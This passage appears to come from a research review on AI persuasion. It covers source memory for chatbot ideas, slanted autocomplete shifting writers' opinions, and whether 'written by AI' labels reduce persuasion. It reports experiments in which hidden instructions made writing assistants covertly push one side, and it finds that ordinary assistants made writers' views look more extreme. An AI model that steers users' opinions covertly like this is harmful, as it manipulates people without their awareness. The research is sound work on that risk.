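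Perfect and Stark think this happens because improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so people later mistake their memory of that work for evidence that they invented the idea. Their experiments provide evidence against several other explanations. Imagining an idea that someone else had already improved did not increase plagiarism, so the added detail is probably not the cause. Plagiarism also did not depend on whether students believed that judges had rated an idea highly, or on whether they improved it for their own use or for an older person's. In an earlier experiment, a financial incentive to avoid plagiarism did not eliminate the effect.

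The resident did something similar when she added her son's lost music lesson to the chatbot's argument. If these findings carry over to AI arguments, people who develop an argument are more likely to claim it as their own than people who only read it.

### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues directly tested whether people remember which ideas came from an AI. They recruited 184 people in the UK and the US, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant received eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or how students could share the work on a group essay.

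Each participant entered five ideas of one to three words for each problem, or 40 ideas in total. They worked alone on half of the problems. On the other half, they had to copy their ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and could edit them only by deleting words. Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, half of the time alone and half with the chatbot. For example, one participant took "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote, without help, about buildings and roads that can withstand floods and storms.

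The researchers did not mention that a memory test would follow, and fewer than one participant in ten guessed it. About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, their own 40 and 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 100. The screen showed the problem and the sentence, but not the original idea.

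| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

The second row matters most for tracing. In about 62 of every 100 cases, these participants claimed as their own an idea that they had copied from a chatbot less than a week before. They did worse than random guessing, which would have been right half of the time because there were only two possible answers.

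Zindulka and colleagues express this result as 95% lower odds of a correct answer. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. At 92.4% correct, the odds are 92.4 to 7.6, or about 12 to 1. At 37.7% correct, they are 37.7 to 62.3, or about 0.6 to 1. Dividing 0.6 by 12 gives an odds ratio of 0.05, so the odds are 95% lower. The number of correct answers fell by 59%, from 92 in 100 to 38 in 100, rather than by 95%. When the starting percentage is close to 100, the odds fall by a much larger percentage than the number of correct answers does.

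People remembered the source of an idea better when the AI had also helped with the sentence. They probably used the sentence in front of them as a clue to where the idea came from. The table supports this when converted into how often people credited the AI with an idea. They did so in 8% of cases when both the idea and the sentence were their own, 38% when only the idea came from the AI, and 36% when the AI had helped only with the sentence. In self-reports, people can therefore mistake the AI's ideas for their own and their own ideas for the AI's.

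The resident got an idea from a chatbot and wrote the letter herself, which is the situation in which participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from. But some of the apparent errors may have been correct answers. If a participant typed their own idea into the chatbot and copied it back, the study would count "on my own" as wrong.

Using AI also weakened item memory, as the generation effect would predict. The estimated probability of remembering working on a solution was 97.6% when people had done everything themselves and 87.9% when they had used AI for both steps. People also claimed to remember about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen, and 39% of the unseen sentences about a problem they had worked on. So if an investigator shows people arguments from a chat log and asks whether they have seen them before, some will probably say yes by mistake.

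### Memory, guesses and confidence

Someone can name the right source by remembering it or by guessing. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each. The person first either recognizes the sentence or doesn't. If they do, they either remember its source or guess.

In this model, participants recognized about 86% of what they had worked on. They then remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they chose "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. This may be because ideas feel like one's own thoughts and polished sentences look like a chatbot's.

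Under the model, people would remember the source of 39 out of every 100 AI ideas they recognized and guess for the other 61. They would guess "with AI" 43% of the time, which adds about 26 correct answers for a total of 65, so two in five correct answers would be lucky guesses. This average over all the AI ideas hides the difference between the 37.7% and 79.3% in the table. The model also treats ideas and sentences separately, so it cannot represent someone who works out the source of an idea from the sentence.

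Participants may also have inferred the source of some sentences from the writing style, which the model would count as memory. More than half said that style, such as tone, grammar or length, could help them decide. But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people in other studies who tried to identify AI text by reading it were right only about 50 to 55% of the time, compared with 79 to 92% for the sentences in this study.

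At the end, participants overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly by an average of 12%, and how many sentences by 6%. This comparison is rough because the researchers' score also gave credit for rejecting unseen sentences. When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, average confidence was 80 out of 100, but only 38% of the answers were correct. In these cases, participants were less than one point more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with about 11 points for work they had done entirely alone. An investigator therefore cannot rely on someone's certainty that an idea was their own.

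### When people only read

Many people never write with an AI and only read what it produces. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such readers register, without prompting, that a text comes from an AI. The researchers asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements. Each statement appeared in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites, three with AI text and three with human text. After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test that included 42 new statements. For each statement, they said whether it was new and, if not, which website it had come from.

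The test relies on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If she has forgotten which website it was but remembers that it was an AI, then if she guesses wrong, she will name another AI, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. If people remember the type of source, their wrong answers should name another source of the same type more often than chance would predict.

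Metzger and colleagues used another processing tree model to estimate whether people who had forgotten which website a statement came from still remembered that it came from an AI. The estimated probability was 0.00, compared with 0.12 for remembering that a statement from a human website came from a human. Participants recognized the statements themselves well, which suggests they had paid attention to them.

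This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because participants hardly remembered the individual websites either. The estimated probability of remembering the exact site was 0.01 for AI websites and 0.05 for human ones, so people may have ignored sources altogether. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a decision probably pays more attention to the source. But people also read plenty of AI text in conditions like the experiment's, such as summaries above search results, where they want a fact and have little reason to notice who wrote it.

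### The sleeper effect

Losing track of a source might also make an argument more persuasive. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect was greater after nine weeks than after five days, a delayed increase they called a sleeper effect. The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, which is anything that makes people distrust a message, such as an unreliable source. If the cue loses its influence faster than the arguments do, people can become more persuaded over time.

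Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this in 1951 by attributing messages to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. In this and related experiments, the trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first. Their influence then faded, while the influence of the untrustworthy sources stayed the same or grew slightly. Hovland and Weiss had expected people to forget the untrustworthy sources, but participants could still name them. They therefore proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message, which Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) call dissociation in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*.

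Dissociation is a problem for anyone who relies on memory tests, because people can remember a source when asked about it without having taken it into account when they decided what to believe. If asked directly, the resident might correctly say that her argument came from a chatbot, even though she never thought of the chatbot while writing the letter.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time by 0.08 to 0.09 SD, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 24. The confidence interval only just excluded zero. The increase was larger under certain conditions:

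- The arguments were convincing in themselves, and the cue was strong enough to suppress their effect at first.
- The cue came after the message. People who know from the outset that a source is unreliable may never take in the arguments.
- People had the ability or the motivation to think about the message.

If people accept an argument despite its source, it has little persuasive effect left to emerge later. Sometimes a distrusted source initially pushes people away from its position, and they later drift back to their original view. Researchers can mistake this for a sleeper effect, or delayed persuasion, even though the message hasn't persuaded anyone.

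Conversations with chatbots are unlikely to produce a sleeper effect. People usually know from the start that they are talking to an AI, and in the experiments on political issues they were persuaded anyway. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured the persuasive effect again a month later, it had shrunk.

The councillor is a better candidate. Suppose he finds the resident's letter convincing, then dismisses its main argument because he learns it came from a chatbot. Some weeks later, he might remember the argument but not its source. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises a similar concern about warnings on false news stories, since a reader may later get the same story from a friend without the warning. The effect would also depend on the councillor distrusting AI enough to dismiss a good argument.

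### Source memory and belief in the same person

It is still unclear whether people who forget that an argument came from an AI keep more of the belief it gave them than people who remember. Zindulka and colleagues chose problems that would not provoke strong opinions or emotions, and did not measure whether anyone believed in the solutions. People may remember the source of a political argument better if the argument surprises or annoys them, because the reaction helps them recall it. They may remember the source worse if the argument fits their existing views and so feels like their own.

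Some older persuasion studies measured both source memory and belief change. In 22% of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín combined, researchers tested whether people still remembered the discounting cue. No study found so far measures both in the same people with an AI as the source. Lin and colleagues came close when they asked returning participants what they remembered of their conversation with a chatbot, but that is different from asking where a particular argument came from.

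Comparing people who remember the source with people who have forgotten it would not answer the question either. Someone who thought hard about a conversation may both remember it better and change their mind more, so the comparison would mix the effect of memory with the effect of attention. A researcher could instead remind a random half of the participants, just before the follow-up rating, that the argument came from an AI. If the reminder reduced their agreement, then forgetting the source was helping the belief persist.

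## Does writing with an AI change the writer's own opinion?

Writing with a slanted AI assistant shifts the writer's own opinion towards the slant, at least for a few minutes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to demonstrate this. In it, 1,506 people in the US wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue the text when they paused. For half of them, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations among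 people with the favourable assistant, and by 0.19 in the opposite direction among people with the critical one.

### Almost half a point on a five-point scale

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this to political issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The first, with 1,485 people, was about the use of standardized tests in education, which was also the subject of the resident's letter.

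*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with three groups. One group wrote a short essay without help. The second wrote with suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. The third had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make its purpose harder to guess.

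On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The scale spans four points, so this equals 11 or 12 points out of 100, slightly more than the 9.4 points produced by nine minutes of argument with a chatbot in the British experiments. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but the effect is large for a tool that most people probably see as a way to save typing.

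In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant typed "In my view," GPT-4 suggested the continuation that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

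The researchers had measured these participants' attitudes weeks earlier, which solved a problem in a 2023 study. In that study, Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they used to think, because people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it. But the assistant had shifted even those answers, by 0.14 SD, so some people apparently misremembered their old opinion. A rating from weeks before is free of this error, and is old enough that few people will feel bound by it. The control group's attitudes did not shift in this way between the two measurements, so drift over those weeks does not explain the result.

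Few participants noticed the slant. Science News reports that about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people found the suggestions unbalanced when they matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when they didn't. If an investigator asks users whether a writing tool is biased, most of those who say yes will therefore be people who disagree with its suggestions.

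Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. A replication by an unconnected team would add more than another experiment from the same group.

### Why would writing change the writer's mind?

The simplest explanation is exposure. The suggestions contain some good arguments, and people who read them change their minds, as they do when they read a leaflet. If exposure were the whole explanation, the arguments would have the same effect whether they appeared in a list or at the cursor as the person writes.

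The main alternative is self-persuasion, the theory that people are more influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by other people's arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, mentioned three versions of it to Dolan. The table also includes belief offloading, in which a person lets an AI form the belief for them. The predictions in the last column follow from the theories, but the experiments tested only some of these predictions.

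| Explanation | How the opinion changes | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | The suggestions contain convincing arguments | A list of the same arguments works equally well |
| Self-persuasion: cognitive dissonance | The writer feels uneasy at having written something she doesn't believe, and adjusts her opinion to fit | The assistant beats the list, most of all when the essay contradicts the writer's earlier view |
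| Self-persuasion: self-perception | The writer infers what she thinks from what she has written | The assistant beats the list, most of all among people without a firm view |
| Self-persuasion: biased scanning | Writing keeps one side's reasons in the writer's mind | The assistant beats the list, but the effect fades as the reasons do |
| Belief offloading | The writer adopts a conclusion because the AI endorsed it | People who trust the AI move most, and learning that it is biased reduces the effect |

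The assistant shifted writers' opinions more than the list did, so exposure alone doesn't explain the effect, though it may contribute. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly because they work the slanted views into their own writing.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the list differed from the assistant in other ways too. People read the list once, before writing, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly as they wrote and continued sentences they had begun. Repetition, timing or a better fit with the writer's own thoughts could each explain some of the extra influence. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers could ask another group to write an essay using the listed arguments without the assistant. If that group's opinions moved as far as those of the people with autocomplete, the writing would be responsible.

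The list also cannot separate the three versions of self-persuasion, because all of them predict the same result. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a specific mechanism. In the 2023 data, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence. They would have expected a series of convincing arguments to change people gradually, so they took this as evidence that exposure to new information was not the whole cause. The evidence is weak, since one good argument in the first suggestion could have the same effect.

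Belief offloading is harder to test because it has a broad and a narrow meaning. Every explanation in the table meets the uptake condition that Guingrich and colleagues set, because in each the AI's output helped cause the belief. In this broad sense, offloading is a name for the result. In the narrow sense, which they contrast with delegation, a person offloads a belief by accepting a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it. Someone who asks an AI to collect arguments on both sides and then decides for herself has delegated the research. They add that offloading can be unintentional, when defaults or framing steer people who never asked for an opinion. Autocomplete fits that description well.

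Some people trust a writing assistant's expertise. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants whose opinion matched the assistant's suggestions said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it lacked knowledge and expertise. But telling people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the average shift in opinion, although the warning should have reduced it if trust were the cause.

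### People who accept none of the suggestions

About 30% of participants in the experiment on testing never accepted a suggested word. According to Dolan, their attitudes also moved towards the AI's position. Williams-Ceci's statement that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions" is less definite, since it could describe an average over everyone. People who accept nothing are also not a random sample. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, the 30% would have started further from the AI's position than the average participant, which would make a shift towards it harder to detect.

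This result favours exposure over self-persuasion less clearly than it first seems to, because people who wrote every word themselves could still have included the model's ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people straight after an autocomplete session, while replaying it on screen, and by analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

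Suggestions tended to appear just as the interviewees paused to think. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment. Rejecting a suggestion could also change what people wrote. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant's suggestions began arguing against them, and so wrote about subjects the suggestions had introduced.

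The logs fit these accounts. On average, writers took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of the 250 seconds they spent on the post. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

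These odds ratios don't isolate the assistant's influence, because the model continues what the person has already typed, so someone who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without one, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

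A count of accepted words is therefore a poor measure of influence. If the resident had written her letter in an editor with slanted suggestions and never pressed tab, every word would be logged as hers. To trace the influence, the company would have to log every suggestion that appeared on her screen. Her own account wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because people who develop an AI's idea in their own words often remember the idea as their own. One interviewee told Bhat and colleagues that the assistant hadn't influenced them "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

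### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. The researchers had expected the advance warning to help, because similar interventions have had some success against misinformation. With 1,097 people spread over four issues and several groups, the experiment could have missed a small reduction, but probably not a large one.

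Other experiments also suggest that a computer can influence people even when they have reason to discount what it says. Costello and colleagues used an AI to change the minds of people who believed in conspiracy theories, even after telling them that the AI would try to. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 study in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had a computer praise people during a guessing game. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did.

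One likely reason is that a warning gives people grounds to distrust the assistant, but they judge each suggestion by whether they agree with it, as Bhat's interviewees mostly did. The participant who had planned to write about benefits accepted the critical suggestions because, though negative, "they weren't wrong". A writer who judges each sentence on its own merits can accept ten true sentences from one side without noticing that the other side is missing. A warning given after the essay has the further disadvantage that the writer has already made the case in her own words.

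Warnings also did not change how people used the text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave each of 669 people a paragraph that an AI had written to express that person's opinion. Some participants had to click through a notice twice, and some versions of the notice warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. People who saw a notice edited the paragraph no more often than those who didn't, and were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

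Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared next to the suggestion. Bhat and colleagues propose moving suggestions that might change the direction of a text into a sidebar, and offering several at once so that none looks like the default. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. No experiment described here has tested whether any of these approaches protects a writer's opinion.

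### Would an ordinary assistant do the same?

The researchers deliberately built the slant into these assistants. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out what a strongly opinionated model could do, and 86% of the full sentences their model suggested supported the intended side. Most commercial assistants are probably less one-sided, so the effect of almost half a point is better read as what a company or government could achieve if it tried. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman calls bias "explicitly built into AI interactions" a very plausible scenario.

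The best evidence on assistants without a deliberate slant comes from Röttger and colleagues. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI version but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said they did so because it reflected their opinion better.

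The AI version made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, to readers who did not know how the paragraphs were written. All three models had similar effects. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make them look more extreme, yet they approved the text that did so.

An ordinary assistant may therefore make the writer's existing opinion more extreme. This would be easy to miss in an experiment like those on slanted autocomplete. If supporters of testing become 4 points more favourable and opponents 4 points less, the average can stay the same. Researchers would have to measure how far each person is from the middle of the scale.

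Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, but did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. If people infer their views from their own text, a writer who approves a more extreme paragraph as an accurate statement of her opinion should become somewhat more extreme herself. This prediction is plausible but has not yet been confirmed.

The exaggeration is also hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly reduce it. The team then had the model write several versions and chose the one predicted, based on earlier readers' ratings, to be closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that fixed the problem this way would have a less popular product.

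### Guesses about the purpose, and how long the shift lasts

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers were studying and answered accordingly. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about the purpose of their study, only about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on people's opinions. The later experiments provide better evidence against this explanation. A one-sided list of arguments hints at the study's purpose at least as plainly as autocomplete does, but it had less influence. Participants who had just heard that the assistant was biased knew roughly what the study was about, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of other participants.

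Someone who has just written an essay in favour of testing may also give a matching answer in the survey to seem consistent, without having changed her mind. The unrelated questions make this less likely but do not rule it out. As with the chatbot experiments, a rating taken weeks later would be more informative.

Neither team took such a rating. The gap of several weeks in the second experiment came before the essay, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient". In the British experiments, persuasion by chatbots lost about 60% of its effect in a month. If Williams-Ceci's effect faded as quickly, the half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 points over the same period.

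But people use autocomplete repeatedly, so small shifts could add up. Suppose a mildly slanted assistant moves someone by 0.1 points each week, and 80% of the accumulated shift lasts to the next week. The total climbs towards 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5 points, and reaches about 0.45 after ten weeks. If only 20% lasts, the total never exceeds 0.125 points. This assumes that every week's suggestions work as well as the first, which is doubtful if they keep repeating the same arguments.

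## Does a label saying "written by AI" weaken the argument?

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI label made almost no difference to readers' attitudes compared with no label. A later experiment with a chatbot had the same result. Comparisons between a supposed AI and a supposed human have had much more varied results. Many people who want labels on AI-made text expect readers to discount an argument once they know that an AI wrote it. They have some reason to expect this, because in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, people doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. But people can give a text a low rating and still change their minds because of it, so Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured attitudes directly.

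### One message under three labels

Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same paper), and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views, because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message would otherwise persuade people. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. They told the rest nothing about the author.

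Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by about 0.1 points. The message did about 1 point better with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the confidence interval, the AI label might have weakened the message by up to about 2 points, or a fifth of its effect, but probably not by more. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

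Most participants believed the labels. About 95% of those with the AI label thought an AI was the author, and 89% of those with the human label thought a human was. Without a label, 39% guessed human, 31% guessed AI and the rest were unsure, so the AI label gave many readers new information.

When the team excluded people who disbelieved their label, the human label's advantage over the AI label grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. This comparison is less trustworthy because it drops 57 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group, and people who doubt their label may also be harder to persuade. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

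The label was flattering because it called the model an expert. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plainer label in July 2026, a week before an EU rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a card and a permanent banner saying the content was AI-generated. The results ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

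The label was largely redundant here, because 98–99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, since many of the American readers learned something from their label and were just as persuaded. Another likely reason is that people can judge an argument without knowing who made it. A reader of the letter about school tests can ask herself whether teachers under pressure would really neglect untested subjects. A photograph, by contrast, is evidence of an event only if someone took it there. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-made images in social media posts reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 SD in one experiment and 0.25 SD in another.

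The results for text also make a sleeper effect less likely for AI arguments, because it depends on people discounting the argument at first.

### When people think the chatbot is human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. Making the model sound more human had no clear effect either.

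The researchers never said that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Those who thought the speaker was human changed their beliefs about as much as those who suspected an AI, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Boissin told Dolan that the result does not mean the source never matters (*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 2025).

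The label seemed to matter a great deal in a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes towards the vaccine. Belief fell by 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

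But the team excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human, which left about 180. If the excluded people moved by 7 points, like the AI-label group, including them would cut the gap between the labels from about 6 points to 4. If they did not move at all, the gap would be less than 2 points. The experiment also had no group that talked to the persuasive chatbot without a label, so it cannot show whether the AI label reduced persuasion or the human label increased it.

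*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants with false political beliefs all talked with ChatGPT, but Goel's team told them that the speaker was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The results suggest that believing the speaker was a human expert increased belief change, while believing it was ChatGPT neither increased nor reduced it. Some evidence from health communication points the other way. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

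### When people prefer to hear it from an AI

People may be more willing to hear the other side from a machine than from an opponent. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people messages that contradicted their views and varied only the supposed source. People were more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it, when it was attributed to Google's chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer. In another study, people were more receptive to a message about gun control when it was attributed to an AI rather than an advocacy group. Those told it came from an AI also felt slightly warmer towards the other side, at 40.5 points out of 100 compared with 36.0.

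In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Tormala says that people tend to dismiss an opponent as uninformed, biased and out to win. Influencers and advocacy groups are easy to dismiss on these grounds, so a comparison with them favours the AI. This doesn't fully explain the AI's advantage, because participants in a further study also rated ChatGPT as less biased than an expert on healthcare. People can also be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

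*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a study in which Tomaino and his colleague Jung had people discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants described an AI's opinions as fixed or not really opinions at all, so they apparently saw little point in trying to change them.

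In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their debate opponent was an AI also moved further towards the opponent's position. But the study did not assign these beliefs at random, so some people may have decided their opponent was an AI because its arguments had persuaded them.

### Labels and bad arguments

A label might matter more when an argument is weak. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw all the comments under only one of five conditions.

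| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
| --- | --- |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People rated sound comments similarly under every label. Compared with no label, the human labels made people more lenient toward bad arguments, while the AI label did not make them noticeably more critical. People who saw the human labels also spent about three minutes less on the task. The study measured judgements of logic, not whether the bad arguments changed anyone's mind.

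The two mixed labels matter for tracing because a writer might honestly choose the wrong one. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. The resident's letter fits the second label better, since the main argument came from the chatbot and she supplied the wording. But she might choose the first, because people who develop an AI's idea often remember it as their own. If her argument were fallacious, the wrong label could lead readers to judge it more leniently.

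Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, studied people's own guesses about the source. Each of 99 Polish students read one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health that was accurate, moderately pseudoscientific or strongly pseudoscientific. The students rated its credibility from 1 to 7 and then said who they thought had created it. While 61.6% recognized that an AI was involved, 28.3% thought the dialogue was between two humans. The two groups gave almost the same average credibility ratings, 4.11 and 4.18 respectively.

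The content mattered much more. The accurate dialogue averaged 5.30, and the most pseudoscientific one averaged 3.36. But only about 28 students thought both speakers were human, so the study could have missed a difference of around 0.7 points between the two groups. The students also guessed the source rather than learning it from a randomly assigned label, and the researchers did not measure whether the dialogue changed their beliefs.

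### How far do these results fit together?

| Experiment | Format | AI compared with | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Reading | No label; human expert | Policy attitudes | No clear difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | No label | Policy attitudes | No meaningful difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | "Expert" | Conspiracy and other beliefs | No clear difference |
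| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs | Human label more persuasive |
| Goel | Conversation | Human expert; layperson | False political beliefs | Human expert label more persuasive |
| Lu and colleagues | Reading | Influencer; advocacy group | Receptiveness | AI label better |
| Tomaino | Conversation | Another participant | Everyday opinions | AI label more persuasive |
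| Nahar and colleagues | Reading | No label; human | Ratings of logic | Human label raised ratings of fallacies |

The difference between reading and conversing does not explain the pattern, because the AI label did better in one experiment of each kind and worse in others. The topic may explain part of it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake. They also suggest that people have become more cautious about AI since the earlier experiments, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

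The findings are easiest to understand when grouped by what the researchers compared the AI label with. Compared with no label, an AI label made little difference to readers' attitudes or their ratings of an argument's logic. When the comparison was with a human source, the result depended partly on who the human was. Arguments attributed to an AI tended to do better than those attributed to an influencer or an advocacy group, but no better than those attributed to an expert. The human's authority doesn't explain every result, since a student or an anonymous commenter has no obvious authority either. Most proposed labelling rules would leave human-written text unlabelled, so Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label the best guide to what such a rule would do.

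### What a label can do

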